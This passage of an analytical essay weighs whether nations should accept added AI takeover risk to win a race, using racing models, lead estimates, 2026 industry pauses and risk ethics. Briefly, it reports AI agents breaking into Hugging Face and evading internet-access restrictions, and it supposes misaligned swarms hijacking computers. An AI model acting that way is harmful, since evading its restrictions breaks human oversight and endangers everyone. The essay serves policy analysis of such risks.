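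Superintelligence could weaken these restraints. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of wider elites or the public. The regime's members could then take more of the nation's output for themselves and control citizens' behaviour in more detail. Victory for either a rival state or one's own might end in rule by a handful of people. One commenter on Davidson's argument isn't confident that things would turn out well even if the American government controlled the world.

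An adviser should therefore ask how likely each side's victory is to end in permanent dictatorship. Suppose a free society's future is worth 1 and a permanent dictatorship's is worth 0.2. If the rival's victory has a 70 per cent chance of ending in permanent dictatorship and her own side's has a 20 per cent chance, the rival's victory is worth 0.44 on average and her own side's is worth 0.84. The ratio of the first to the second, *r*, is about 0.52.

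If she had compared a foreign dictatorship only with a free society at home, she would have put *r* at 0.2. In the earlier illustration, where value is proportional to share and haste raises her side's share from 50 to 90 per cent, an *r* of 0.2 would allow an added risk of about 31 percentage points. Putting *r* at 0.52 reduces this to about 18 points. The acceptable risk is lower still if a rushed, secretive project would also make dictatorship at home more likely, because haste would then make her own side's future worth less.

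### A bad century and a permanent one

A regime's crimes today don't show that its whole future would be worthless. If a rival's rule produced nothing of value for a hundred years and then gave way to a society as good as one's own would have been, the loss over a billion years would be one part in ten million, and *r* would be almost exactly 1. For someone who cares mainly about people alive now, those hundred years would eliminate nearly all the value, and *r* would be close to 0.

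Anyone who cares about the long-term future therefore has to estimate the chance of lock-in. If the regime either stays as it is forever or reforms soon enough to do as well as one's own side, *r* is the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities:

| Chance of lock-in (illustration) | Locked-in rule worth 0.5 | Worth 0 | Worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
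| 90% | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

Even if a regime's permanent rule would be as bad as a free society's would be good, *r* ranges from 0.8 to −0.8 depending on whether the regime's rule can last. Obedient AI makes lock-in much easier to imagine, because it would not refuse orders or change sides, as human police and soldiers may. But a regime might never get reliable control of its AI, or its leaders might choose successors with different ideas. A detailed account of how the regime would stop all later change is better evidence for a low *r* than a list of its present abuses.

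Mild governments can also lock in mistakes. One possible catastrophe that Moorhouse and MacAskill list is a first generation permanently fixing its unreflective values, when deeper reflection would have led it to very different ones. A liberal democracy could lose much of the future's value without any tyrant if it treated all digital minds as property forever because its voters had never thought of them as anything else. A rival that kept such questions open for longer might do better on that point, even if its government were harsher in the meantime.

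### What would make *r* high, low or negative

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the value of a future by the gambles someone would accept to get a better one, and *r* can be measured the same way. Someone might be offered a choice between a future certain to be run by the rival and a gamble in which her own side runs the future with some probability and the universe is otherwise empty. If she thinks the two are equally good when that probability is 80 per cent, her *r* is 0.8. If she would take the gamble at 10 per cent, her *r* is below 0.1, and she would accept a 90 per cent chance of an empty universe to avoid the rival's rule. Many people who describe a rival's victory as the end of everything would hesitate to take that gamble.

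A high *r* can be reasonable even if the rival's government isn't good today. It is reasonable if the rival's rulers would leave most people free to live as they like, or would at least be generous with resources they don't need. It is also reasonable if their rule could change later, or if one's own side would be likely to make similar mistakes.

*r* would be low only if something stopped the rival's future from improving. Its rulers might permanently ban dissent and moral inquiry, or follow an ideology that requires using every galaxy for a purpose nobody else values. They might also keep everyone comfortable on Earth but leave the rest of the universe unused, which would be a small loss to someone with ordinary wants but an almost total loss to someone whose ideal requires vast numbers of good lives.

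Oppression alone does not make *r* negative, because a future full of unfree people whose lives are still worth living is better than an empty one. For *r* to be negative, the suffering has to outweigh everything good. Suppose a regime uses 10 per cent of its resources to support good lives and 1 per cent in ways that cause suffering, and leaves the rest idle. Its future is worse than an empty one if, per unit of resources, the suffering is more than ten times as bad as the good lives are good. A regime that tortured digital copies of its enemies might meet this condition. So might one that ran its economy on digital workers who suffered, even if none of its leaders intended cruelty.

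An adviser who isn't sure what kind of regime she faces can average the values of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. If she gives a 60 per cent chance to a future worth 0.8, a 30 per cent chance to one worth 0.2 and a 10 per cent chance to one worth −1, her *r* is 0.44. If haste again raises her side's share from 50 to 90 per cent, she should accept an added risk of up to about 21 percentage points. If the worst regime were worth −5, *r* would fall to 0.04 and the limit would rise to about 38 points. More than half of that limit would come from a one-in-ten chance of a regime that has never existed. She would therefore need good evidence that such a regime could arise abroad and that it was less likely to arise at home.

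## Whether taking the risk gains the share

Good evidence that a rival would rule terribly justifies a higher risk of misalignment only if taking that risk is likely to stop the rival from ruling. Some people who think moving faster can do this also take misalignment very seriously. They believe that a long lead for democracies would produce a better division of the future and also make AI takeover less likely, in which case there would be no tradeoff between the two.

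### The case for a democratic lead

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), which includes his case for American primacy, Aschenbrenner says that every month of lead matters for safety. He most fears a tight race through the intelligence explosion, in which democracies and authoritarian states abandon caution because each thinks the other is about to finish. A healthy lead, he thinks, would give the democracies some margin for error. He expects China to become competitive once its leaders grasp what is at stake, unless American laboratories become much harder to steal from. Theft matters so much to him because, as the *Summary of Situational Awareness* explains, American safety efforts become mostly irrelevant if another state takes the weights of an advanced model (the numbers that training produces, which are all one needs to run it).

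Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis. That gives him a stake in people believing it, though it could still be right.

Amodei, the head of an AI company, came to a similar view. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of racing, quotes his hope that democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and reach an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview from February 2025, he compared powerful AI to a new country of ten million polymaths of Nobel Prize standard. A state with such a population would gain in science, industry, intelligence and defence all at once. By January 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he wanted democracies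 to outpace autocracies while taking enough care to avoid catastrophe.

Eight months later, Amodei decided that they were moving too fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm as misaligned as those agents but more capable could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying that year's models to understand dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

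His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei still holds much of his older position. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports him as saying that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, beyond which Chinese projects could move ahead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes his wish for a lead "as large as possible". In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

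Aschenbrenner now wants to start using the lead immediately. He would keep advanced chips and stolen weights out of Chinese hands, which he thinks could widen the lead over the next three to five years, and would use some of the lead to work on safety. This is a better plan than simply going faster, and it weakens the argument for haste. A state can lengthen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and only speeding up requires it to skip precautions. Someone who fully agrees with him about the value of a lead could still favour the cautious option together with tighter chip controls.

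### A model of two racing teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model how much safety a given lead allows. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and the other team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds the other winning. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks the other team's success is as bad as a disaster. So 1 − *e* is the same quantity as *r*, the relative worth of a rival's future.

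Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. Once the leader has chosen *s*, the follower has two possible replies:

- It can stay behind. The leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It then wins, and expects about *s* − *D*.

Overtaking is better if *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. If the leader is any safer than *D*/*e*, the follower will cut corners and win. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader chooses

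**s = the smaller of 1 and D/e**

which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give. With *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower expects 0.2 whether it stays behind (0.4 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2), so it has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower would expect 0.25 from staying behind and 0.3 from overtaking, and the leader would lose.

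The table gives the probability of disaster, 1 − *s*, for leads of different sizes.

| Enmity e | Worth of rival's future r | D = 0.1 | D = 0.2 | D = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

On this model, Aschenbrenner is right that a longer lead allows more safety, but halving the follower's enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, *e*, but only the follower's enters the derivation, because the leader cuts corners out of fear of what the follower will do. An American government that wants room for safety therefore has reason to care how Chinese leaders expect to fare if America wins. If it doubled its lead from 0.2 to 0.4, but in a way that convinced them they were facing an eternal 1991 and raised their enmity from 0.5 to 1, the probability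 of disaster would still be 60 per cent.

The model also weakens the case for haste because the added risk doesn't change who wins. When capabilities are public, the stronger team always comes first. At *e* = 1 and *D* = 0.2, that team accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster to win a race it would also have won if both teams had been completely safe. Taking more risk helps a team only if the other doesn't respond. The same is true in the game by Roussel and colleagues, where two equal rivals return to even odds if both race.

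Armstrong and colleagues also find that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. Suppose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2, and enmity is 1. By their formulas, two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, choose complete safety. If each team knows only its own capability, the probability of disaster is one third, and if both teams know both capabilities, it is about 42 per cent. With five teams, the probability is 60 per cent even when no team knows any capability. The added risk from more teams is a problem for anyone who wants more countries in the race for the sake of fairness.

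These percentages are not estimates of real risk. Nobody knows how many months of lead correspond to *D* = 0.2. Real teams also disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and a team that wrongly thinks its AI is safe may take a huge risk even if it feels no enmity. The model leaves out rivals that hate their opponents so much that they would prefer a disaster to losing (*e* above 1), as well as followers that copy or attack the leader.

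### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman's argument centers on attack. They grant two assumptions made by people who call for a race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect their own survival. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival that saw the project nearing completion would think its existence was at stake. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional bombs, hoping the fighting would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

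The rival might prefer to steal the technology, but that doesn't rescue the strategy. If theft is possible, the rival keeps up and the lead disappears. If theft is impossible, the rival has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways out, and none looks attractive:

- The rival hasn't realized what superintelligence could do, in which case there was nobody to race against.
- The leader keeps its progress secret, which is hard when a project needs enormous amounts of electricity, many suppliers and a large staff.
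- The rival expects to win, which means that the race is so close that no time is left for safety.

If the assumption of a decisive advantage is correct, loss of control is also more likely. A system could suddenly surpass every army and every other AI only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave little time to test it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that two states in this position face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back if the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But the figures are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 12, racing would be better whatever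 the other state did, and the states would face a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects a lone winner to control its AI, escape attack and stay free will put the payoff much higher than Katzke and Futerman do.

Another of their examples shows how a government could persuade itself to race. The government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will build, because 10 is less than 20. But suppose it values a Chinese-run future at *r*, on a scale where extinction is 0 and winning is 1, and thinks a Chinese system would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. If it also values a future without superintelligence at 1, building is worth 0.9 and holding back is worth 0.8 + 0.18*r*, so it should hold back if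 *r* is above about 0.56.

Advocates of a lead can reply that they never wanted such an extreme race. A state might seek a general advantage in AI that builds up gradually and never threatens anyone's nuclear deterrent, and Katzke and Futerman accept that this needn't involve a race to superintelligence. This more limited goal makes war less likely, but the state would also gain much less, because an advantage modest enough to reassure a rival would not settle the future of the galaxies.

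A stronger reply is that no state would dare to bomb American data centres, since the retaliation could be as bad as the defeat it feared. China's response so far fits this. Its government has invested heavily in domestic chips and models. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". But nobody has yet come close to building the kind of system Katzke and Futerman have in mind. China's restraint while it is about half a year behind is weak evidence of what it would do if it expected to be permanently at another state's mercy.

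### How much lead extra risk can gain

How long a lead lasts depends partly on how quickly the follower can copy. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. They do so even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, or about nine times as much by the estimate in Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

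ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers progress faster by following American companies. They train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy similar training material for less, and may benefit from espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States, rather than six or seven, if it couldn't follow in these ways.

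This reduces what rushing can achieve. An American company that skips six months of testing to release a better model also lets Chinese developers learn from that model six months sooner. For the same reason, caution loses less of the lead than it appears to. If learning from American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold each new model for six months longer before release, Chinese developers get newer models to learn from about six months later, and the gap may hardly change. ChinaTalk adds that such delays don't slow development inside the companies, so they do less for safety than a real slowdown would.

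Limits on computing power or on automated research would slow development itself and, according to ChinaTalk, would use up much of the American lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability requires several times as much computing power as the last. If the multiple were, hypothetically, ten, a developer that gave up half its computing power would fall behind by only about a third of a step. Parrack thinks the American advantage in computing power will matter more as AI improves, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, and more AI workers throughout the economy.

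That advantage could shrink. Parrack considers whether China might pool its chips when American companies can't, and whether export controls might fail. NDTV reports that Chinese companies can rent advanced American chips in South-East Asian data centres, and that Washington hesitates to press harder because China could cut off rare earths. Chinese developers are also good at economizing. According to figures Kumari cites from one measurement company, some Chinese models can handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it tracks for around a fifth of the cost.

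All this evidence comes from a time when companies sold their best models to the public. In an intelligence explosion, a company might keep its best system to itself and use it only to build the next one. Rivals would then have no outputs to copy, and a lead of a few months gained by rushing might grow into a large one. Aschenbrenner and other advocates of a lead care most about this situation, and the present gap of six or seven months is weak evidence of how large the gap would be then. Rivals could still try to steal the system, but the company could guard against theft with better security, which doesn't add to the risk of misalignment.

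### What restraint cost in 2026

The behaviour of the AI companies gives some idea of what a developer gives up by being cautious. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leading team behaves the same way in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a team is only as careful as its lead allows.

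Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

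According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers lost no time, a six-week delay by every American company would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor. In the worst case, two such periods in a row could use up four to six months, which is most or all of a six-month lead. American companies would lose less of their lead if they kept working on other things while they waited, or if China depended on American models to keep up.

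OpenAI's first pause was shorter. The company reports in *Path to Astra* that in August it stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. It began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the interruption can't have set it back much. In September it again paused training of its most capable models, after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access.

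These pauses are limited evidence because they lasted only weeks, while the advocates of caution want months or years. But they show that companies in fierce competition can stop for a while without collapsing. They also show why a company's loss from pausing is a bad measure of its country's loss. A customer tired of waiting for Anthropic can switch to Google, which leaves America's lead unchanged. ChinaTalk expects that even if all the American companies slowed down, the revenue they lost wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones.

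The companies' motives are disputed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the race. A leading company can gain from a rule that keeps competitors in their current positions. That possible gain is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to set the pace, but it doesn't show that the pace should be faster.

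Other critics think Anthropic's strategy feeds the race. Amodei hopes that a careful company at the front will pull the rest towards better practices, which he calls a race to the top, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to race to the top, and that others will copy both. Nations may likewise copy one another's haste.

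### From a lead to a national share

Even a lasting lead might not give a nation a much larger share of the future. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. A country with slightly better models still needs factories, energy, engineers, minerals and allies to turn them into power, and China is strong in several of these.

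If AI spreads through the economy as electricity did, the country that uses it best may gain more than the country that invented it. Katzke and Futerman think rivals could then keep rough military parity. Kumari reports that Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for 41 per cent of all downloads on Hugging Face in the previous year, more than American models. Downloads are a crude measure of influence, but they show that a country can trail in capability and still have its models distributed more widely.

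Anyone who defends haste has to assume that AI will become powerful enough to make up for weakness in everything else. Bauschard replies that we then need a reason to think the United States would still control it. An AI might be strong enough to overwhelm China and still weak enough for Washington to control. But the stronger the AI needed to gain the larger share, the less we can rely on experience with weaker systems to show that it would remain under control.

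If China attacked before the project was complete, the United States might keep its lead but be badly damaged by the war. This damage should be counted in the break-even formula as a reduction in V₁, the value of the future under the hasty option, because it doesn't depend on AI takeover.

### Whether the citizens would get any of it

In 2024, Aschenbrenner hoped that Americans could rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" to keep a victorious United States free. Katzke and Futerman doubt this, because a system that gives a state a decisive advantage over foreign armies also gives the few people who control it a decisive advantage over their own country, which makes a coup much more likely to succeed. They suggest that to prevent this, the AI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders.

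Designing such a system is a political problem as well as a technical one, because somebody has to decide which orders the AI should refuse and who may change the rules. A project in a race would have to settle this quickly and in secret, without public input. So haste may increase the risk of tyranny at home even if the AI does exactly what its operators ask. Kumari reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two great risks of AI.

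There is little direct evidence about whether a democracy would survive winning, because no state has ever had power of this kind. Public debate and competition between companies currently offer some protection. Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law to ban superintelligence permanently. Several companies compete at the frontier, so no single group controls all the most capable systems. A government that wanted to go as fast as possible would be tempted to merge those companies into one project and classify the work, which would remove both safeguards.

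Caution also has dangers. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. A regulator with the power to stop any company could favour its friends, and strict rules could leave the industry to the few firms that can afford the lawyers. These are real problems, but a slower process gives courts, legislators and journalists more time to notice them.

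Doubts about the lead, the share and the citizens' freedom compound, and together they greatly reduce the risk worth taking. In the earlier illustration, haste was certain to raise a nation's share from 50 to 90 per cent, the cautious option carried a 10 per cent risk of takeover, and takeover and rule by the rival were both valued at 0. The table adds these doubts one at a time, using invented probabilities.

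| Assumption (illustration) | Break-even added risk |
|---|---|
| Haste is certain to gain the larger share | 40 percentage points |
| Haste has only a 60% chance of producing a lasting lead | about 29 |
| A lasting lead also has only a 50% chance of producing the larger share | about 17 |
| Haste also lowers the chance that the nation stays free from 90% to 80%, and an unfree nation counts 0 | about 8 |

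These figures apply to someone who thinks the rival's future is worthless. She should reject a rushed and secret project if she thought it would cut her own country's chance of staying free from 90 per cent to less than about 73 per cent, even if it added no risk of AI takeover.

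## Who may impose the risk on whom

Everyone on Earth would bear the added risk of AI takeover, but only one nation or group of nations would get a larger share of the future. So even if an adviser applies the break-even formula correctly and the result favours haste, she still has to ask whether her government may act on it.

In the first illustration, haste raised a state's chance of victory from 50 to 65 per cent, cut its rival's chance from 45 to 20, and raised the risk of takeover from 5 to 15. Suppose the state is the United States and the rival is China. A farmer in Zambia expects to live equally well whichever wins. If she values takeover at 0 and either victory at 0.8, haste lowers the expected value of her future from 0.76 to 0.68. For an American who values his own country's victory at 1, China's at 0.3 and takeover at 0, haste raises the expected value from about 0.64 to 0.71.

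Haste also improves the farmer's prospects if an American victory is worth 0.8 to her and a Chinese one is worth less than 0.48. A government that claims to race on humanity's behalf therefore needs evidence that its rival would treat outsiders worse than it would. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, doubted a similar claim about the Cold War. He granted that American governments respected their own citizens' rights far more than Soviet leaders did, but thought they had shown no more concern than Soviet leaders for people in their client states. He asked whether one would rather be a dissident in communist Poland or in Iran under the Shah.

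### Counting everyone equally

Impartial consequentialists judge an action by its results for everyone and give each person's interests equal weight. They count the farmer's loss as much as the American's gain, and people outside the United States outnumber Americans by more than twenty to one.

This way of thinking can favour either the bolder policy or the more cautious one. *Immoral Risks*, a critique of nuclear deterrence, cites an earlier utilitarian argument that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided war after American disarmament. If casualties are all that matter, deterrence is better only if it makes nuclear war at least fifteen times less likely. Someone who thought it did could accept the argument and still favour keeping the weapons.

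Many people object that a high total expected value doesn't justify every way of distributing the danger. An impartial consequentialist could approve of gambling with billions of unwilling people's lives for a slightly higher expected value. *Immoral Risks* goes on to argue from duties rather than total value.

### Favouring one's own citizens

Most people think a government may do more for its citizens than for foreigners. One way to represent this is to give each citizen's interests extra weight. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, a nation that counted only its own interests could accept about 4.5 percentage points of added risk to go from half of the future to all of it. Suppose that its citizens are 4 per cent of humanity, that people elsewhere neither gain nor lose from the division, and that takeover would harm everyone equally.

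| Weight of a citizen (illustration) | Break-even added risk |
|---|---|
| Foreigners count for nothing | 4.5 percentage points |
| 100 times a foreigner | about 3.6 |
| 10 times a foreigner | about 1.3 |
| Same as a foreigner | about 0.2 |

Even these figures are generous to haste, because the rival's citizens would in fact lose their half.

The weights also make no distinction between endangering foreigners and declining to help them. A father may pay for his daughter's tutor when other children have none, but he may not speed through a school crossing to get her to an exam on time. Few people object when governments spend far more on their own hospitals than on foreign ones, but many more would object if a government saved money by dumping poison in a river that flowed into the next country. So someone who thinks a citizen should count ten times as much as a foreigner in the aid budget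 can't assume the same weight applies when deciding how much danger to impose on foreigners.

States impose some risks on foreigners, for instance by running nuclear power stations near borders. But those risks are small, and neighbours often impose similar ones in return.

### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualists object to adding up gains and losses across people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a contractualist as someone who pursues her interests in a way she can justify to others, who have interests of their own. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. Contractualists usually compare one person's complaint with another's, so small gains to a billion people can't outweigh one person's terrible loss.

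*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) describes a debate about risk that philosophers usually frame as one between two views. On the *ex ante* view, a person's complaint against a risky decision depends on her prospects at the time of the decision. On the *ex post* view, it depends on what actually happens to her.

Judged *ex ante*, the farmer loses 0.08 from haste and the American gains 0.075. Her complaint is slightly stronger, so haste would be wrong even if most of humanity were American. But if the American valued a Chinese victory at 0, he would gain 0.15, and comparing people in pairs would favour haste even though billions of people in the farmer's position would lose. Contractualists who want to avoid this result can adopt a stricter rule that permits a risky activity only if it leaves nobody worse off in expectation. That rule forbids haste unless the farmer also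 has reason to fear the rival.

The *ex post* view has a different problem. After an AI takeover the farmer has lost everything, however low the odds were. But she could suffer the same loss under the cautious option, where the risk is 5 per cent, so a test that considers only the severity of the harm gives no reason to prefer a 5 per cent risk to a 15 per cent one. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen finds problems in both views and proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

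An AI takeover would take control from everyone at once, so each person's risk of losing control is the probability that takeover happens. This largely avoids a dispute about risks that will harm only some people. If a vaccine will kill one child in a million, each child has a tiny complaint beforehand, but one will have an enormous complaint afterwards. Philosophers disagree about how much it should matter that nobody knows which child it will be.

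### Rights, consent and compensation

A right not to be exposed to any risk would forbid driving, surgery and most of ordinary life. A narrower right could forbid only risks above a fixed probability, but *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, calls it implausible to set that threshold without considering the benefits of taking the risk.

People accept the danger from other drivers partly because they drive too, or depend on those who do. Zambians, however, would bear the risk from American AI without imposing a similar risk on Americans. In *Contractualism and risk imposition*, Lenman (2008) considers a principle that gives moral weight to the aims an action is consistent with, whatever the agent intends. An airline that pays for proper maintenance acts consistently with the aim of protecting the people it flies over, but a developer that skips six months of testing to stay ahead does not.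 Lazar (2017) adds that harming an innocent person is worse the more likely the action was to harm someone innocent. On this view, if an AI takeover followed, a government that had accepted a 15 per cent risk would have done a more serious wrong than one that had accepted 1 per cent.

Contract theories suggest judging the risk by whether the people exposed to it consent. Nobody could obtain actual consent from eight billion people, and a rule that let any of them veto haste would presumably let others veto caution. It is more useful to ask whether the farmer would have good reason to agree, which may depend on what she gets in return.

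*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as necessary to justify risky activities. Nobody could provide it after a takeover, so it would have to come in the futures where the gamble succeeds. In the illustration, the United States could make up for the farmer's added risk by raising the value of an American victory to her from 0.8 to about 0.92. That might take only a small part of its several billion galaxies. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise, so she would be unwise to agree unless something could make it keep the promise.

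### The risk in holding back

Defenders of haste reply that caution also imposes a risk. In the illustration, caution raises the rival's chance of victory by 25 percentage points, and nobody has asked Americans or the Taiwanese whether they accept that. It would be unfair to require everyone's consent for haste but no one's for caution.

It is only a partial defense of a state that pauses to say, as is usual, that its rival would be the one oppressing people. McMahan rejects the view that people are never responsible for what they fail to prevent, since it would excuse someone who let a stranger come to harm. A government that could safely prevent a tyranny would have a strong reason to do so. But rushing to build superintelligence isn't safe. It is more like steering a crowded ferry over rocks to save one swimmer. The danger to the swimmer may justify some risk to the passengers, but they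 still have a complaint if the captain ignores the danger to them.

Self-defence is a stronger justification, and the traditional rules for just wars give some idea of its limits. *The Logic of Deterrence* (Kenny, 1985) lists non-combatant immunity, proportionality and the hope of victory among these rules.

The farmer is clearly a non-combatant, but a hasty government wouldn't be aiming at her, so the main question is whether the danger to her is proportionate. *Deterrence and Deontology* explains that a use of nuclear weapons can be disproportionate because it causes too much violence directly or because it creates a high risk of escalation. By the same reasoning, risking an AI takeover could be disproportionate even if no takeover happened. If a takeover would kill half of the eight billion people now alive, adding ten percentage points of risk would mean 400 million expected deaths. That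 could be proportionate to preventing a permanent and horrific tyranny, but hardly to keeping a country in first place.

Accepting a higher risk of misalignment to defeat a rival may fail to protect anyone's liberty, because the system could escape control. Self-defence also normally requires an actual or imminent attack, and a forecast that a rival will one day rule the world is a much weaker reason to endanger bystanders. If better security or tighter chip controls would reduce the threat, taking the extra risk isn't necessary.

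Kenny considers the objection that a victim of aggression isn't responsible for how the aggressor responds to resistance. For example, a woman has no absolute duty to submit to rape, even if she expects resistance to bring further violence. He agrees that the aggressor bears the main responsibility for any deaths, but thinks a government shares responsibility if it foresaw them and went ahead anyway. A government that built a misaligned superintelligence would have less of an excuse, because the superintelligence could kill people without any further decision by a hostile government.

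### Better red than dead

Cold War bumper stickers read "I'd rather be dead than red" or "Better dead than red". The essay *I'd Rather Be…* observes that the first suggests a choice for oneself and the second a choice for a nation or the world. Kenny is willing to believe someone who says he would rather die than live under Russian rule. But Poles were already living under the kind of rule the West feared, and Kenny doubts that even in the worst days of martial law they wanted the West to end their agony by dropping a nuclear bomb on Warsaw.

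In 1958, the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued about whether human extinction would be better than Russian rule over the world. According to *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Hook thought it would be, because Russian rule would be so dreadful. Russell replied that the future might be immensely better than the past as long as people survived. As an example, he said that only a generation separated Genghis Khan, whose times he thought horrible, from Kublai Khan, whose times he thought admirable. He conceded that Hook could have found plenty of examples on the other side, and that his own appeal to hope was "not a logical argument".

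Hook (1962) argued that communist rule might last because a world dictatorship with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. People who resisted Hitler had the advantage that some countries were still free or still fighting him. Hook also doubted that a war would end the free world, and he asked why resisting communism should be wicked if resisting Hitler had been just. Kenny replies to such arguments that Hitler's own side caused most of the deaths in his war, so we can't use the total to judge how many people his opponents' successors may kill.

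Russell's hope depended on one ruler succeeding another. Hook feared what people now call lock-in, and obedient AI that hunted down dissidents would make that much more plausible than nuclear weapons did. But this doesn't support his view (if Russell reports it fairly) that extinction would be better.

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell argued that people have no right to gamble with extinction even at low odds, because nobody would be left to try again. This is a strong reason to give extinction enormous weight, but it is an incomplete rule for choosing between haste and caution, because caution usually involves a gamble too.

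Gregory Kavka defended nuclear deterrence with his Disaster Avoidance Principle, which McMahan quotes. It applies when people can rank the possible disasters and their probabilities but can't measure them reliably. Under the principle, they should choose the option with the lowest overall probability of disaster. If AI takeover and the rival's victory both count as disasters, their combined probability in the illustration is 50 per cent under caution and 35 per cent under haste, so the principle favours haste.

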